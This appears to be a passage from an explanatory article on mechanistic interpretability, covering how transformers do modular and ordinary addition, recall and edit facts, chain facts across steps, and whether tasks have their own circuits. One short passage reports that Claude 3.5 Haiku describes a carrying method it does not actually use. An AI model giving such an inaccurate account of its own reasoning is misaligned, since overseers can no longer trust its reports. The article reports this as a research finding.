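The model turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The model then combines the coordinates of a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

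For example, suppose a model adds 10 and 5 on a twelve-hour clock. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 5 is at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). The first identity gives −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, the position of 3, which is correct because five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The attention heads and the MLP block do the multiplications in these identities.

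To choose an answer, the model gives each candidate c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, the number eight above the right answer scores 0.998, because eight steps take it almost exactly once around the circle. The model therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, that wrong answer would get a total of 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

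The evidence for this account is unusually strong. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85 percent of the variation in activity. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the formulas' values, accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose by only 3 percent. Removing everything from the logits except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 percent. If the account is right, the output depends on ten directions in the MLP block, one sine and one cosine for each frequency. Deleting them made the model perform worse than uniform guessing.

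Knowing the algorithm also let the team track how it formed during training. The circles became useful between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the model still failed on new pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs rose suddenly later, as training removed the memorised answers, so accuracy alone would not have revealed most of the learning.

### Same task, different algorithm

Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the algorithm above the Clock. They trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm, the Pizza, in those whose attention heads gave every token the same fixed weight.

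The Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 5 on the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint is (−0.18, −0.18), at an angle of 225 degrees. Doubling that gives 450 degrees, which is the same as 90, so the answer is again 3. The network doesn't need to multiply to double an angle, since

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. The Clock has to multiply one input by another, which is easier with ordinary attention because a head multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input.

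The Pizza has a characteristic weakness. Midpoints lie close to the centre when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, and at the centre there is no angle to read. On the clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The score for candidate c shows this as an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in such a network's embeddings, this formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its logits, compared with 75 percent for the Clock's formula. Using several circles makes up for the weakness. One network got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three.

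The team gradually switched between fixed and ordinary attention and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms. Wider networks needed more attention before they learned the Clock. But many networks learned neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Some used lines or more complicated curves instead, which the team left for later work.

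The 2025 paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* cites earlier research that found far more frequencies in simple MLP networks than in transformers. It proposes that a single, more abstract procedure underlies the different circuits. If so, networks could share an algorithm while differing in the details that a circuit diagram shows.

An algorithm can also look messy because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they use only a few when the frequency analysis is suited to multiplication. The networks turn multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms, which are exponents in modular arithmetic, and add these exponents like hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which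 is 5.

### A later year

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a task in which GPT-2 small has to give a war an end year later than its start year. They found a circuit in which the last few MLP blocks raise the probability of years later than the start year. Particular neurons promote the later years and suppress the earlier ones. The circuit is also active on related tasks that don't involve wars or dates.

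In 2025 Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* looked for this circuit again with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 features. It traced one prompt, with the start year 1711, and then measured how the most influential features affected every possible end year for every possible start year.

Some features partly matched the known circuit. One strongly promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year was 90. Another affected the output only when the start year was 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. Other features promoted even numbers after odd ones, multiples of five, or numbers ending in 2 after numbers ending in 1. One influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

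The transcoder found relevant parts with much less manual work, but Goodfire judged the result less clean than the original account. The transcoder wasn't necessarily wrong, since the team chose its features from a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined many prompts, and measuring each feature separately misses how features work together. Still, someone with only the transcoder's features might well have missed a general greater-than mechanism.

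### Helices and heuristics

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a single circle isn't enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent a number a using a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for several periods T

The period is how far one can count before returning to the same point on a circle. A circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and one with period 2 tracks whether the number is even. Adding a component that grows steadily with the number stretches each circle into a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When they moved an activation to another number's place on the helix, the output changed accordingly.

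"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm, in which attention heads and MLP blocks combine the helices that represent a and b into the helix for a + b. The paper also describes the activity of individual neurons in terms of these helices. Its interventions are good evidence that the models use the helix. Llama got 98.0 percent of the sums right and GPT-J got 80.5 percent.

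In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached the seemingly different conclusion that models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a simple rule that one neuron carries out, such as promoting results in a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits. For example, they classified one neuron in layer 30 as promoting results from 4 to 6. The number tokens it promoted most were "5", "005" and "05", followed by less obviously related ones such as "948". Many such neurons together can make the right answer score highest, though none of them can add on its own.

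Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines partial answers. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it computes 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5. If the estimate put the sum in the nineties, a final digit of 5 would leave only 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer to an addition problem, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People learn this method at school, but the attribution graph doesn't show the model using it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately. The graph is an approximation, so it may miss other paths. Even so, a model's description of its own method is weak evidence about the circuit it used.

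### Six months after August

The most detailed account of arithmetic in a full-size language model covers how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about the calendar. Feucht and colleagues found that when asked "what month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle, where moving halfway around from August would also lead to February.

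The model's mistakes had already suggested something like this. It was always right when the question didn't go past December, but its accuracy was 55 percent on questions about up to 24 months that did. Passing December should be no harder than passing June if the months are arranged in a circle.

The team first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the month with the number of months to add, and located this step in the MLP block of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. The model combined the inputs in the same place for days of the week, hours of the day and ordinary sums. The month circle was present at the word "August", but no circle for the answer appeared reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs.

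If calendar questions and ordinary sums share an adder, swapping results between them should work. The team took the activations that represent the result of "6+8=" and copied them into a question about months, and the model answered "February". Across different sums, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. For days and hours, the swap worked at least 40 percent of the time.

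Copying in the other direction gives even better evidence. When researchers moved the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model answered "14", not "February" or "2". In over 60 percent of these swaps it gave the sum or the sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, also produced different numbers after the swap.

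The swap can also show where a wrong answer comes from. For example, the model fails on "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. On month questions the model got wrong, the team still recovered the right sum in 63 percent of swaps. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

### 6 + 8 on several circles

Feucht and colleagues next trained linear probes on ordinary sums to find circles with different periods. Periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 stood out, which suit numbers in base 10. Using the same probes, they also found these circles in the calendar questions, even though months repeat every 12 and days of the week every 7.

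Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes the method as several small additions done in parallel. Each row of the table below shows the sum of the angles of 6 and 8 on one circle, minus 360 degrees if the sum is 360 or more.

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19 … |
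| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24 … |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14, 34, 54 … |
| 50 | 43.2° | 57.6° | 100.8° | 14, 64, 114 … |

Only 14, 114, 214 and so on appear in every row, because these five circles can't distinguish numbers that are 100 apart. This fits the strange results in which the model gave the sum plus 100. The researchers suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for calendar questions, since the sums are always small.

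The smaller circles can help a model tell neighbouring numbers apart, even though the larger ones make them redundant in principle (a position on the circle of period 10 already shows whether a number is even). On a circle of period 100, 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn one into the other, while on the circle of period 2 they are on opposite sides. When the team switched off just two neurons that track odd and even, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

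To test whether the model uses the circles, the researchers changed the sum's position on them. On "four months after March", where the sum is 7, moving it to 6 on every circle should produce June instead of July. On average over many prompts, this worked well for months, days, hours and ordinary sums, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Results for single prompts were uneven, and the change mostly failed on "three months after January".

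The tenfold amplification weakens this evidence. The result shows that later layers can extract an answer from the circles, but a signal at normal strength might not be enough to determine the answer. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that the circles in layer 18 may not fully override what later layers compute. The swaps between prompts needed no such amplification, so they are better evidence for the shared adder, though they don't show that it uses only circles.

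### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the neurons that do the adding, the team searched layer 18 for neurons whose output overlaps unusually strongly with the directions where the sum appears. They found 28, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that MLP block. Almost all the neurons that matter for calendar questions are among the 28 that matter for ordinary sums.

The table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers switched off either these neurons or all the others in the same block. The calendar questions go no further than one full cycle, such as 12 months.

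| Task | Normal | Only the 28 left on | Only the 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Llama's MLP blocks differ slightly from the standard kind. Each neuron takes two readings of the residual vector h, multiplies them and writes the result in a fixed direction d:

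SiLU(g · h) × (u · h) × d

Here g and u are the directions the neuron reads, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Built-in multiplication helps with adding on circles because the identities for the Clock multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the number of hours to add.

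In one neuron, the first reading is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the number to add is one more than a multiple of five, so the neuron responds to "six hours after 15:00". This rule is narrow on its own, but six neurons with a period of 5 write to the same circle, each in its own direction, and their outputs add up to an arrow that points roughly to the correct remainder. Groups of neurons with the other periods do the same on their own circles.

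The 28 neurons don't account for all of the arithmetic. With only these neurons left on in their block, most of the extra mistakes came when both numbers in an ordinary sum were large. The researchers chose the search's cut-off by eye and probably missed some neurons with long periods. The model also does better than chance with all 28 switched off, so other parts must help.

The results for days of the week are harder to explain. The swaps made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues are confident that the model uses the 28 neurons for days, but say they don't understand how it numbers them. They didn't study how later layers turn 14 into February, questions that count backwards, or other models.

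### Are heuristics and circles rivals?

"Bag of heuristics" and adding on circles can describe the same neurons, though the first suggests a collection of unrelated tricks and the second a single algorithm. Someone who looked only at the neuron above would record a rule about multiples of five. But it is one of six neurons with the same period, whose rules cover different parts of a circle and work together to find the remainder.

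This works less well for rules about size, such as promoting any result from 4 to 6. Neurons with long periods, or neurons that read the steadily increasing part of a helix, might appear to follow such rules over a limited range of numbers. Haiku's path for estimating the rough size of a sum could be similar. But Feucht and colleagues didn't match their 28 neurons with the ones in Nikankin and colleagues' bag of heuristics, so some of those heuristics may have nothing to do with circles.

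Feucht and colleagues found that neurons with the same period write to the same circle, and that one set of neurons handles both hours and ordinary sums. If the neurons followed unrelated rules, there would be no particular reason to expect either result. The circles therefore explain more about the 28 neurons in Llama than a list of separate rules does. Whether this is also true for other models and other operations is still an open question.

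Adding this way also doesn't require a separate 0 or 1 for the carry. That might be why Mueller and colleagues had trouble isolating a carry in the same model.

### Errors near a carry

Longer sums are harder because a model writes the answer from left to right. Before it writes the millions digit, it has to know whether the digits to the right will add up to another million. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token. One of its failures was

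651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401

The answer is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The first wrong digit is in the millions, where 7 + 9 + 2 = 18, so the model should write 8 unless there is a carry. The digits to the right add up to 899,060, or 0.90 of a million, so the carry should be 0, but the model wrote 9, as if the carry were 1.

Wen and colleagues call the 0.90 the carry potential, Φ. In their account, the model estimates Φ with some random error and rounds down to get the carry. If the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the probability of a wrong carry is

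Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the fractional part of Φ, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. They estimated σ at about 0.05 for sums of three numbers. The formula then gives a 2 percent chance of an error in the example, 42 percent if Φ were 0.99 and almost none if it were 0.5. The errors did cluster near whole numbers, and the formula fitted their frequency with an R² of 0.80. For sums of five numbers, σ rose to 0.25. At that level even a Φ of 0.5 would produce a wrong carry about 5 percent of the time.

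The activations often still contained enough information to correct the mistake. The team trained one probe to read the column's own sum and another to read the carry potential. When the two readings implied a different digit from the one the model had chosen, the software substituted the implied digit. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 percent. The carry is the main weak point, since in a separate test with a stricter consistency check, giving the software the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0 percent, while giving it the true column sum raised accuracy only to 90.5 percent.

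This account predicts the model's errors better than it explains how the model adds. Most of the measurements come from the last layer, just before the model outputs a digit. If the model gives 8 and 9 similar probabilities, its activation there will probably lie between those for 8 and 9, whatever method it used to add. Pushing that activation towards 9 will also tend to produce a 9. An approximate path like the one in Haiku would make mistakes in the same places, but Wen and colleagues haven't traced which heads or neurons in Qwen3 estimate the carry.

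## How do models recall facts and chain them together?

A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it can't work out from the words "Space Needle" that the tower is in Seattle. It has to store that fact in its weights during training and retrieve it when a prompt calls for it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where this happens in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers.

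### Tracing a fact to the end of a name

Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt. On a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. They then restored one activation at a time from the run without noise and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

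Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual vector at the subject's last token ("le", if the model splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le") recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the model is about to output the answer there.

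Meng and colleagues tested whether the MLP blocks merely pass the subject along. They restored the residual vector but froze the MLP blocks at that token in their noisy state. Restoring an early layer then had little effect, while restoring a later one worked almost as well as before. The MLP blocks between those layers must therefore add something that the answer depends on.

Meng and colleagues proposed that a middle MLP block works like a memory. Its neurons' activations form a key k that identifies the subject, and its second matrix W turns the key into a value Wk that holds facts about the subject. If so, a small change to W should be able to replace one fact. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), computes

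Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where Λ is a vector chosen so that Ŵk equals the desired new value v, and C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and k has length 1, so Λ = v − Wk. Suppose k is (1, 0), its old value is (2, 0) and its new value is (0, 2). The edit adds (−2, 2) to the output for k and nothing to the output for the perpendicular key (0, 1). A key that partly overlaps, such as (0.6, 0.8), shifts by (−1.2, 1.2), so a similar subject could pick up some of the edit. Including C limits this interference with common keys.

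On a standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8 percent of the time after a ROME edit, up from 22.2 percent before. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 percent, so this result alone is weak evidence for the memory account. Meng and colleagues gave more weight to a harder test with made-up facts, where ROME's edits carried over to reworded prompts without changing answers about other subjects, while rival methods did only one of the two.

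### Three steps to an answer

Causal tracing shows which activations matter but not how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-step account of this process, based on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. One of the paper's prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple".

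First, early MLP blocks add facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token, including facts the prompt doesn't ask for. Geva and colleagues converted this vector into scores for vocabulary words and took the top 50. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In later layers, nearly half of the top words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten early MLP blocks in a row reduced this share by about 88 percent, while switching off ten attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

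Next, information about the relation, here ownership, moves to the last token of the prompt. The researchers blocked attention from the last token to chosen words over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60 percent, but this effect appeared in later layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

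Attention heads then extract the one fact that fits the relation. For 68.2 percent of prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token had the model's final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP blocks. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads do more than copy whatever is most prominent there.

Attention heads may also store some of the knowledge. In 30 percent of GPT-2's extractions, a head's weights linked a token of the subject to the answer, which suggests that MLP blocks don't hold all the facts. Converting vectors into words is only approximate, particularly in early layers, but errors in that conversion can't explain the effects of blocking attention.

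Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that models recall facts through several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up, rather than through a single route from subject to answer. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", one mechanism might promote everything associated with the Colosseum, including "Rome" and "Italy", while another promotes names of countries. Neither alone would determine the answer, but only "Italy" would get support from both.

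### Editing a fact somewhere else

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing works best in the layers where tracing locates a fact, as it should if tracing finds where the model stores it. They found almost no relationship across 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and a related method normally edit, but ROME still changed them. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8 percent.

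Almost every edit worked, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. But tracing also predicted little for other editing methods and on other measures, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases. Even when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation.

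Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, so the best layer to edit may not be the one where the model normally gets the answer. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP block could store any fact, though edits to GPT-J also worked well outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong, and tracing did help in choosing which token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than elsewhere.

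Successfully editing a fact at some location is weak evidence that the model stored it there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that edits at random locations could be as effective as retraining the full model. ROME's success therefore shows that a middle MLP block can hold a new fact, but it takes experiments such as freezing these blocks to show that they supply facts the model already knew.

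### From Dallas to Austin

Some questions need two facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could use a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which presumably appear together in many texts.

Lindsey and colleagues found both a longer path and a shortcut in an attribution graph of this prompt. On the longer path, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together these activate features for saying "Austin". The shortcut is a parallel path from Dallas to Austin.

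Suppressing groups of features in the original model had the predicted effects. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. When the features for saying a capital were suppressed, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

In the best test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded which "California" features were active. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The second step must therefore read the state from these features. Swapping in places that weren't US states sometimes required activating their features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

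### When the middle step goes missing

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) measures how often models take the intermediate step, which one successful swap can't show. The paper tested Llama 2 models on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Stevie Wonder, the singer, links the two facts. Mentioning "Superstition" instead of another song made "Stevie" more prominent in the model's activations about 70 percent of the time. Strengthening that signal moved the model's answer closer to the one it gives for Stevie Wonder's mother about 60 percent of the time. Both happened together in about 40 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance. That rate varied widely by question type, exceeding 80 percent for up to 23 percent of types. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

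A model can also reach the right answer through a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), by much the same team, searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. The question linking Dallas to Austin would surely be excluded, since many documents mention both. The team then counted how often a model that answered both single questions correctly also answered the combined one without writing out the middle step.

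The best models scored over 80 percent when the bridge was a country, such as when naming the national anthem of the country where a university is located. They scored about 6 percent when it was a year, such as when naming the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. The first figure rests on much less data, because only 166 of the 7,232 questions have a country as the bridge, while 6,975 have a year. Models did far better on all types when they could write out the steps. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, also found that models bypassed facts they needed, and improved the models' reasoning by boosting recall of those facts.

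A model can fail to combine two facts that it can recall separately. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this sometimes happens because the model runs out of layers. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to identify John Lennon early enough for later layers to look up Yoko Ono. If the second lookup happens late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact.

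To see when a model had found the bridge, they inserted the vector at "Imagine" into a separate prompt for describing an entity and checked whether the model described John Lennon. They then tried to repair failures by back-patching, which means copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one at the same token and running the model from there, so that it uses some of its layers a second time.

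| Model | Average layer where the bridge first appears: right answers | Wrong answers | Failures fixed by back-patching at the end of the first fact | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
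| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The bridge appeared later in wrong answers than in correct ones for only four of the six models, and for one of those the difference was tiny. The failures that back-patching fixed are better evidence, but a failure counted as fixed if back-patching worked for any pair of layers, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs. Biran and colleagues therefore present back-patching as a way to analyse models, not as a practical remedy.

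An experiment on a small model trained from scratch supports the idea that a model's upper layers lack some of the facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught an eight-layer transformer many invented facts, then used only some of them in two-step training questions. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in those training questions, but it kept failing, however long they trained it, if it had seen the second fact only on its own.

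The proposed explanation is that the lower layers can answer a single-fact question alone, so the upper layers only have to pass the answer on and never learn to look up the fact. Consistent with this, a simple linear map could predict the final vector from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but not for two-step questions. Making the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so that the model ran the same layers twice, fixed the failures. This is the clearest account of why the second step fails, though it may not apply to pre-trained models, which are trained on facts in far more varied contexts.

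Models don't always recall the facts in a longer chain one after another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, read entities out of Llama 3 8B with the same kind of description prompt. On four-step questions that the model got right, the final answer first appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the subject later, at layer 5.6. On two-step questions, the usual order held. They propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including likely answers, and that later attention layers select among them.

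An early answer could also be a guess from the wording, since a question that asks for a continent has only a few possible answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that readings from early layers are noisy, though the inversion remained after their filtering. They also found that this early recall influenced the final answer, more so in weaker models and on longer chains. Early recall therefore seems to be part of how the models answer, and it may be another kind of shortcut.

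### Recognising a name

All of these questions concern facts that the model has learned. If someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it responds that it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, it answers "Pickleball".

Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal to "can't answer" features that seem to be on by default whenever Haiku acts as an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen these "can't answer" features. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress both the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features, so Haiku can answer. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

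In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find similar features in Gemma 2. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine".

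Boosting the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. The feature came from autoencoders trained on the base model, before chat training, so that later training probably built refusals on a distinction already present in the base model.

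These features also affect the last step of fact recall. In Gemma, the heads that extract facts attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and boosting the unknown-entity feature made them attend less even to known names. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

But a model can recognise a name without being able to recall the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of its "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made it decline instead. His name was probably familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. This is a single example, and parts of the circuit haven't been identified. Boosting the unfamiliar-name features didn't make Haiku refuse the question about Michael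 Jordan, and many of the other interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

### Inside the lookup

In all these accounts, researchers can see a name go into the MLP blocks and facts come out, but not how the blocks match the two. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind investigated how a model stores facts in superposition by studying a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays.

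The team isolated five MLP layers of a pre-trained model that could look up an athlete's sport almost by themselves. The layers took the sum of the vectors for the tokens in the athlete's name and produced a new vector. On a filtered set of athletes, a linear readout of that vector gave the right sport 86 percent of the time. The team ruled out some simple explanations of how the layers did this, but judged that it had mostly failed to reverse-engineer them.

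A model couldn't recall every athlete's sport just by adding up a score for each part of the name. Suppose Michael Jones and David Smith play basketball, while Michael Smith and David Jones play baseball. Both pairs contain the same four names, so their scores have the same total, and no set of scores can put both basketball players above a cut-off and both baseball players below it. The layers therefore have to respond to combinations of names. If the facts are in superposition, each neuron helps recognise many unrelated athletes.

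The task probably adds to the difficulty. People can understand Llama's 28 addition neurons as a group because sums follow a rule, and someone who knows the rule can predict what the neurons will do with new numbers. No such rule links an athlete's name to their sport. Even someone who understood every weight in those five layers might be unable to summarize them in much less space than a list of the athletes and their sports.

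## Does each task have a circuit of its own?

Researchers talk about "the IOI circuit" or "the greater-than circuit" as if each task had its own piece of the model. This assumes that the model uses the same parts for every example of a task and different parts for unrelated tasks. The usual tests of a circuit check neither assumption. Removing a circuit may ruin performance on a task only because the circuit contains parts that every task needs, and a circuit may be faithful on average because it combines parts that different examples use.

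Li and Subramani call these two properties consistency and specificity. They measured both on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of science exam questions. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

### Two scores

Each prompt i first gets its own circuit Cᵢ, made up of the 10 percent of nodes with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit S_P contains every node that appears in at least a share P of these prompt circuits. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

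Reuse@P = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Suppose three prompts have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. If P is 50 percent, the task's circuit is {a, b, c}. It covers three quarters of each of the first two circuits and half of the third, so reuse is 67 percent.

For specificity, let Δ(A,B) be the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit. Then

specificity gap = Δ(A,A) − average of Δ(A,B) over all other tasks B

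If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on sums by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points. A gap near zero means a task depends on its own circuit no more than on other tasks' circuits.

Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts per task to find the circuits and 200 others to measure accuracy. The table gives their results with P at 50 percent.

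| Nodes | Attribution method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The same whole attention heads and blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much harm as removing the task's own. Neurons recur less consistently, but removing a task's own neuron circuit does much more harm than removing another task's. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

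### Blocks that every task needs

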